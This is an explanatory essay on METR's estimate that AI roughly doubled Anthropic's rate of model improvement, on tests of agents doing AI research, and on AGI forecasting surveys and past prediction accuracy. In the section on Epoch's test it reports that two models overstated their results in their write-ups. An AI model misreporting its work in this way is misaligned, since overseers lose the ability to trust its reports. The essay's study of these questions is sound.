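METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half people full-time, and that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and employees' use of AI. According to Mowshowitz, they also saw scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

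METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's models gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani quote METR's plainer summary in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, which is that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

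METR's overall judgment, which also reflects interviews and the redacted evidence, has a wider range. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Much of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic had not released. The company's technical report on Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump at Claude Mythos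 Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

### From 1.9 to 1.7

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. The new rate of progress is 1.9 times the old rate, so on that guess AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

If the causes multiply instead of adding up, AI's part would be 1.9 to the power of 0.8, or 1.67, so the choice of method makes little difference. The inputs matter much more, and METR is more confident that AI caused a majority of the acceleration than that it caused 80%, so the table also shows a share of 50%.

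| Overall acceleration | Speedup from AI if its share is 50% | Speedup from AI if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.24 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.72 times |
| 3 times | 2 times | 2.6 times |

The 1.9 is also an average over the year since October 2025, while the 80% describes the situation in October 2026. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. So AI's average effect over the year was probably smaller than 1.7, though its effect by October 2026 could have been larger.

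### Faster staff and faster progress

If AI made Anthropic's staff 1.7 times as productive, the company's models would improve less than 1.7 times as fast. Some progress comes from training with more computing power, which doesn't directly increase when researchers become more productive. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to finish, however quickly they work.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of past progress came from more training compute and half from better software. Suppose also, as in the earlier example of fully automated research, that with the same chips software progress rises with the square root of labor. If AI multiplies staff productivity by *p*, then

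overall speedup = 0.5 + 0.5 × √*p*

| Staff productivity | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.15 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 5.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times |

On these assumptions, a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress requires staff to be nearly six times as productive. If experiments never had to wait for chips, a 2.4-fold increase in productivity would be enough.

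Anthropic's employees report even larger productivity gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them little thought and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. In the table, a twelvefold gain gives an overall speedup of 2.2, which helps explain how METR could find the surveys consistent with a doubling of progress but still give them little weight.

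METR has been wary of such surveys for some time. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It asked for a larger sample and more precise response options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

The amount of code staff write is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day as they had before 2025. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, ran the figure through several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if each new line was as good and as concise as the old ones.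 Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and that is a big assumption, since AI can easily write more lines than a task needs.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a clearer definition of a productivity gain. A company has a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if its AI is just as valuable to it as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI. The faster work would include meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level with Mythos.

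If that was right, the square-root formula puts Anthropic's overall speedup from Mythos below 1.5. METR's estimate can also be right only if newer models raised productivity a great deal within months, or if experiments hold research back less than the formula assumes. Anthropic redacted METR's details on bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is more likely.

### Weak points in the estimate

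METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. The public version omits key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment more than they should. Even full publication might not settle the question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

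The published part is also less precise than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR varied its method, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR's explanation is that either Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

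Like any benchmark index, AECI covers tasks that software or another AI can grade. METR isn't sure how far the acceleration extends to work with vague goals, where models did much worse in the previous evidence on time horizons. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes differences among the newest models harder to measure.

METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The comparison period in its overall judgment began in March 2024, before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found that progress sped up with those models, through a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. Developers had changed several things at once, including how much reinforcement learning they used and how long models could reason.

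There is good reason to be cautious about the 80%. Progress had already accelerated by a similar factor when people found a better way to train models, so an acceleration alone doesn't show that AI caused it. METR's case that AI is the main cause depends on what it learned inside the company, most of which outsiders can't read.

The estimate could also be too low. METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates were still rising, or to the effect of automating more research tasks. It found no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

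### What agents still fail to do alone

According to METR, Anthropic's research is going faster mainly because AI assists people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life." Tests elsewhere have had similar results.

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs down to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to the company's November 2026 report on research acceleration. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers find AI useful, although the company doesn't pay list prices for its own models.

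Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports a harder test, in which two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method. Because of that knowledge, the task tested their ability to implement an idea more than their ability to come up with one.

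Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered in work that was still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question their own way may be demanding judges. Still, as in Epoch's test, the agents could build and run experiments but were poor at finding something worth knowing.

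### How these results fit together

An agent that fails more than half the time can still save a researcher time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person does the task from scratch. With a 23% success rate, the average time is 2.8 hours, so delegating is hardly worthwhile. At 46%, the average falls to 2.1 hours, making the person 1.4 times as fast, and at 79% it falls to 1.1 hours. People can also do other work while agents run, so the real gain may be larger.

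AI can also speed up research without producing good research ideas. Suppose engineering takes 80% of a project's time, and choosing the question and judging the results take the other 20%. If AI makes only the engineering ten times as fast, the project takes 28% as long, a speedup of about 3.6 times. METR could therefore find a real acceleration at Anthropic even though both Epoch and Kirgis and colleagues found that agents were bad at research.

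But in this example, even if the engineering took no time, the project would go at most five times faster. To speed it up further, AI would have to take over the choosing and judging, or at least help people do them faster. The speedup from AI assistance could therefore level off. For the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 to come true, AI would have to become good at the part of the work it failed at in these tests.

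The findings are compatible, but they fit the lower half of METR's range better than the upper half. A sixfold gain in productivity from agents like OpenAI's would require generous assumptions. But Anthropic's staff had newer models than the two that did worst in Epoch's test, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that AI companies run their models with vastly more compute than outsiders can.

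### How people reacted

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

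He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks," including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The analysis would help most if it included some of the intermediate measures missing from METR's report, since another headline multiple from the same index would add little.

The redactions drew the sharpest criticism. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, argues that the public got a conclusion without the evidence, and compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI that had not yet reached twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was only slightly below twofold. Anthropic suspected that this estimate was too high, but also thought a speedup of more than twofold was plausible.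 Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it could easily give readers the impression that the speedup was well below twofold. In *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the broadcaster KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." The public version of the August report made the acceleration look smaller, which is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic was exaggerating its progress to investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

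METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who devised the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, went further, concluding from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

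Mowshowitz was less surprised than METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. He changed his views only slightly, because people at the AI companies had been describing something like this for months. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%, to allow for the estimates being wrong or research running into a bottleneck. He also suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

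Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on the share of its research that AI does. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than those already automated. Epoch's test gives some reason to doubt that, because inventing a better method seems to be among the remaining tasks.

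### What to watch in 2027

If AI is speeding up its own development in a feedback loop, the rate of progress should keep rising. A second year at 1.9 times the old rate would be very fast progress, but it would mean the boost from AI had stopped growing.

Benchmark scores will show the difference only after a delay. In July, METR (2026) called acceleration in capabilities a lagging measure, because researchers can observe it only after a company has built a model with those capabilities. Direct tests of research ability should give earlier warning. The thresholds below are rough extrapolations from the 2026 results.

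| Observation | If acceleration continues | If it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, November 2027 | Well above 201 | About 201 at a steady 1.9 times the old rate, or 188 at the old rate itself |
| OpenAI agents' unaided success on two- to four-hour research tasks, October 2027 | About 84% or higher | Below about 60% |
| Share of an unseen human training method's gain that AI achieves | Most of it | Still close to 15% |
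| Work that people judge as a whole | AI meets the standard for staff | Scores rise only on tasks that software can grade |
| A repeat of METR's study | AI-driven speedup clearly above 1.7 | At or below 1.7 |

The index figures start from the record of 174 in November 2026 and the earlier trend of about 14 points a year. The figure of 201 is a generous estimate of the acceleration's effect because it applies Anthropic's multiple to a trend for all developers. METR's estimate for all developers was only 1.4, which would give a top score of about 194. A single strong release can move the record by several points, so a year's results will distinguish 188 from 201 more reliably than they will distinguish 194 from either.

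The 84% figure depends on the odds of success continuing to grow as fast as they did between March and October. OpenAI's researchers will probably hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would keep the success rate down even if progress continued. A fixed set of tasks would avoid that problem, but the test of inventing a training method can't use one, because it needs a new human method each time, published after the model's training data ends.

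METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the 2026 acceleration, but if companies expand their training runs more quickly in 2027, faster progress that year will be weaker evidence that AI is speeding up development. A company could measure AI's effect more directly by randomly choosing some projects to run without its newest model for a few weeks. This would set back a company in a race, but much less than misjudging how fast its own models are improving.

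The measures may also diverge. If index scores kept climbing while AI still achieved only 15% of the gain from new human methods, the most likely explanation would be that better AI assistants were making people faster. Progress could then stay well above its old rate for years without an intelligence explosion. If AI began to match new human methods by the summer, an early date for the Superhuman AI Researcher would look much more likely, even if the index had not yet changed.

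## What do surveys and forecasting panels expect, and why do their answers differ?

Most AI researchers work outside the few companies that build the most advanced models, and their median forecasts are later than the dates those companies' leaders give. AI Impacts has surveyed these researchers four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, also includes economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Some respondents to recent polls think AGI already exists, while one median forecast is 2098. Much of that range comes from how the organizers worded their questions, and some from whom they reached and when.

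### Four surveys since 2016

Portfolio reports the year by which each survey's combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the FAOL dates for 2022 and 2023 come from Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart's journal paper on the 2023 survey.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of FAOL |
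|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The HLMI date hardly changed in the first six years, then became 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which came out between the two. But AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, so part of the change may come from asking different people. The five-year shift that followed is better evidence that researchers changed their minds, because the venues stayed the same and the questions hardly changed.

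Researchers' forecasts haven't always moved in that direction. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, and the group's date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was so small that this change could have been due to chance.

For the latest survey, the organizers emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organizers removed people they had invited by mistake. They think the sample probably has too few people from frontier AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

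A low response rate would matter most if people with strong views about AI were more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in *FAQ* that her team tries to prevent this by describing the topic only vaguely in the invitation and paying respondents about $50. In 2023, when 15% responded, the team compared respondents with people who hadn't answered. People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to take part, and they expected HLMI earlier, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but defends them as better than the unstated guesses policymakers would otherwise rely on.

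### Why is full automation 56 years later?

The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) appears in more than one survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the median respondent in 2016 expected a 50% chance of FAOL within 100 years. By 2022 the HLMI and FAOL dates were 105 years apart, and the gap has narrowed in each survey since.

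Differences between the two groups can't explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigns the questions at random. The statistical analysis doesn't explain it either, because the gap also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey reports. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

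The only real difference in the instructions is that people asked about HLMI must assume that science continues without major disruption, while those asked about FAOL can allow for a war or some other disaster. But in 2023 the combined answers gave just over a 50% chance of HLMI by 2051 and only a 20% chance of FAOL by then. For disasters to explain that gap, researchers would have to see about a 60% chance of one that held back automation before 2051. Nothing else in the survey suggests they are that pessimistic. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly severe.

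The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. People forecast the automation of several particular occupations before they reach FAOL. Someone who has just been thinking about surgeons may wonder which job will be automated last, while a question about "every task" is easier to answer in the abstract. People may also find it harder to separate what machines could do from what employers and customers would accept when they have a particular job in mind, even though they are instructed to ignore adoption in both questions. AI Impacts could test the effect of order cheaply by showing half of the HLMI group the same list of occupations first.

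Until someone runs that test, the gap is a reason to distrust both dates, not just the later one. Writers who quote a date usually choose the earlier one. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found that seven gave at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the FAOL date.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. It asks half the respondents for the year by which a milestone will have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it will happen within a fixed number of years. Adamczewski reports these median answers from 2023.

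| Milestone | When asked for years | When asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Researchers give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2043 if they are asked for a year, and by 2063 if they are asked for a probability. The choice of question shouldn't matter, but it shifts the date by 20 years. The headline date of 2047 combines the two.

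The effect also appears for nearer milestones. Adamczewski found that when people were asked how likely machines were to be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among people asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

It isn't clear which form of the question better captures what researchers believe, or whether most of them had a settled belief before taking the survey. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on this question undefined. Changes between surveys are safer to use than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts asks the questions in the same mix of forms each time. A bias that adds ten years to one survey should add roughly ten years to the next.

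### Turning answers into one date

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a standard type of curve, to each person's three answers. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year.

A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match a respondent's three answers exactly. Some of the fits are very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, reducing the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. Still, when Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through all three points, the combined result barely changed.

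How individual forecasts are combined matters more. Suppose three researchers give chances of 2%, 10% and 90% that a milestone will arrive by 2045. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. If they give 20%, 95% and 99% for 2150, the mean is 71% and the median is 95%. A few confident people raise the mean above the median for near dates, and a few doubters pull it below the median for distant ones. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted.

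Adamczewski's preferred analysis uses the median and pools the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions, on the grounds that they are two ways of asking the same thing.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

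The 2110 date for full automation of labor (FAOL) comes from his own table and is six years earlier than the published one. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean here, but he is much surer that readers should see how widely researchers disagree. In the pooled answers, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

Pooling the answers stops people from quoting whichever date suits them, but the pooled date, 2073, is a compromise between two sets of answers that can't both be right. I wouldn't treat it as a better-informed forecast than either set.

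The FAOL date is even less of a consensus. When Adamczewski plotted individual forecasts for 2080 and 2100, he found a large cluster near 0%, another near 100%, and few forecasts near 50%. The 50% date of 2110 mostly reflects the relative size of the two clusters.

### LEAP and its strict question

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a series of monthly surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute set up to track what different groups believe about AI and why. Computer scientists are a minority of its experts. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

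Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the four groups of experts, so the economists and think-tank staff may not be the reason for the panel's late dates. That finding came before the panel's AGI question, so it doesn't rule out a difference there, but it makes a large one less likely.

LEAP's median expert dates AGI to 2050 and its median superforecaster to 2047, but these dates depend on a strict definition. AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one, such as psychotherapy, would mean it didn't qualify.

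This makes the question resemble FAOL. If mentioning occupations leads AI Impacts' respondents to give later dates, it may do the same to LEAP's panelists. That could help explain why LEAP's date is later than AI Impacts' date for HLMI, even though HLMI is harder as defined. LEAP could test this explanation by asking half its panel the HLMI question.

LEAP's definition also requires the AI to be commercially available. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. A company could therefore have an AI that met the rest of the definition, and be using it for research, well before LEAP's date.

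Panelists may not all have had the same event in mind. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the milestone as a commercial system that exceeds "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks." Beating the top human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but doing so on "the vast majority" of tasks is easier than doing so in every occupation.

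LEAP also relies on its own panelists to judge outcomes that have no clean measure. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI outcompeting any human software engineer and writing prize-worthy novels. A commenter pointed out that panelists had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and the institute corrected its description. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate could have answered 25% for "rapid" if they expected a quarter of the panel to choose it. The AGI question avoids this problem because panelists forecast whether a majority will agree, but they still have to predict how strict their colleagues will be.

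Superforecasters seem to have become less cautious relative to the experts. In the panel's first results, experts tended to expect more progress where the two groups disagreed. By spring 2026, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and METR's eight-hour software tasks.

Those answers are quickly becoming outdated. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert also gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. METR's November results suggest that the best models are already close to that, although the 80% figure is an estimate. An expert who was wrong by several years about that milestone should probably expect AGI earlier too, but the change may be smaller, because the strongest doubts about AGI concern messy jobs, not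 self-contained programming tasks.

One of the panel's next two waves dealt with risks and the other with possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the wave on benefits.

### Metaculus and the need for a breakthrough

The Metaculus users' median of 2033, from February 2026, is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date, but the two groups were forecasting very different events. The Metaculus forecast is for a single AI system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, and can direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. The same system must also average 90% on exam questions across many subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-style programming problems at the first attempt.

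The test doesn't require AI to do anyone's job, to be affordable or to be on sale. AI can now mostly handle the exam questions and interview problems, so the date depends mainly on the robot task and how demanding the judges are. AI could take over much office work before a robot could reliably complete the car task.

Other surveys cover what kind of progress AGI needs rather than when it will come. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Skeptics often cite this figure, and it counts against the view that larger models alone will be enough, but it doesn't show that those respondents think AGI is far off.

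A more recent poll, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), shows why. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. That puts the median at around 2029.

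Yet 52% of the same researchers said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought it was already here or at most five years away, at least 18% held both views. They may expect the breakthrough soon, perhaps with AI's help, or they may not have considered whether their answers were consistent. The sample is small, and a news site's online poll lacks AI Impacts' safeguards against enthusiasts being more likely to respond. I wouldn't put much weight on 2029, but the overlap shows that researchers can think AGI needs a breakthrough without thinking it is decades away.

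### Who is missing, and how old are the answers?

Staff at frontier companies see more of the technology than outsiders do, but many own shares in their employers, which gives them a reason to believe, or at least say, that progress will be fast. Academics have less access and different incentives. For example, a professor who has spent a career on an alternative to large language models has some reason to hope that scaling fails. Sarma and colleagues warn of the opposite bias in surveys of AI researchers, which may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

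The difference in outlook seems real. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more skeptical that AI would set off explosive growth in its own abilities. Even so, 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Because the researchers were few and chosen for their prominence, the study can't show how large the divide is across the field.

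Expert panels struggle to recruit people from the leading AI companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts on AI risk. It lists the type of employer for 227 of them, of whom 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies. It gives the region for 211, of whom only 17 were in Asia. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had studied in Asia expected advanced AI earlier than others did. If the same is true of people in Asia generally, a forecasting panel with a similar makeup could give later dates than a more representative one.

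If every researcher's answer counts equally, the absence of frontier company staff from the AI Impacts survey explains very little of the gap between its date and the forecasts from inside those companies. Suppose these staff should make up a tenth of the sample, the survey reached none of them, and all of them are certain that HLMI will arrive by 2044. The average would then reach 50% when everyone else gives a 44% chance, which on the 2023 curve moves the date from 2047 to about 2044. Their absence matters much more if their answers deserve extra weight because of what they have seen, and no survey can settle whether they do.

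The age of the answers probably matters more. The 2042 date is two years old, and in roughly the year before that survey, the HLMI date had moved earlier by five years. At that pace, it would now be around 2032. One interval is a poor basis for a trend, but assuming that AI researchers still expect 2042 is also a guess, and one less likely to be right.

All of these surveys also predate METR's November report on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how people already worried about an AI takeover went from alarm to near panic within weeks, while some who had been more skeptical partly changed their minds. They are a small group, and many of them know one another, so their reaction isn't a good guide to what the thousands of researchers on AI Impacts' mailing list now believe. Sending that list the same questions again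 would be the quickest way to find out.

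## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Since surveys and panels give such different dates, it would help to know whose earlier forecasts came true. Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI in 2050, but researchers have made dated predictions since the 1950s, and since 2019 several organizations have run forecasting contests on questions with answers due within a few years. The famous early predictions were much too optimistic. In the recent contests, most participants expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

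### The founders' predictions

Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the prediction. In 1960 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do." Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

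People still quote these predictions as a reason to discount new ones. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the originals and thinks later writers exaggerated the hype. In the same passage as his prediction, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so he may not have been predicting anything like HLMI. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald."

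The founders were still far too optimistic. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected one in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to around 1994, give or take ten years. Each time, he predicted a wait of 16 to 24 years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 59% expected human-level AI by 2022, and the rest correctly expected it to take longer.

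Muehlhauser's history also weakens the argument that AI has had repeated waves of failed AGI forecasts. He dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied specialists' decisions in narrow fields, and by then most researchers had grown wary of predicting human-level AI. That leaves one clear episode of overconfidence, which is a reason for caution but a weak basis for estimating how often such forecasts fail.

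The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that AI's methods at the time had basic limits. Muehlhauser finds his critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, but few AI researchers replied to it. Arguments about what current methods lack may likewise be more useful for judging today's forecasts than the founders' failed forecasts.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years off. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Of the 62 they labeled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They found less support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from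 death. Only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts' predictions about AI were no different from anyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake. The column they had read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Some people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong counted the predictions again by who had made them.

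| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the groups of forecasters look quite different. People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to work on it, and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Muehlhauser sorted a 65-forecast version of the collection and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and one blogger's interviews.

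The only forecasts in the database that could have failed by 2012 were those that were too early, because a forecast that is too late can't fail until AI arrives. The joke also doesn't fit the larger surveys since then, in which the expected wait for HLMI has kept shrinking.

### How to score a probability

Most of these early predictions gave a single date, so they were simply right or wrong. Someone who gives a 10% chance to an event that then happens is harder to grade. The most common method is the Brier score:

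Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

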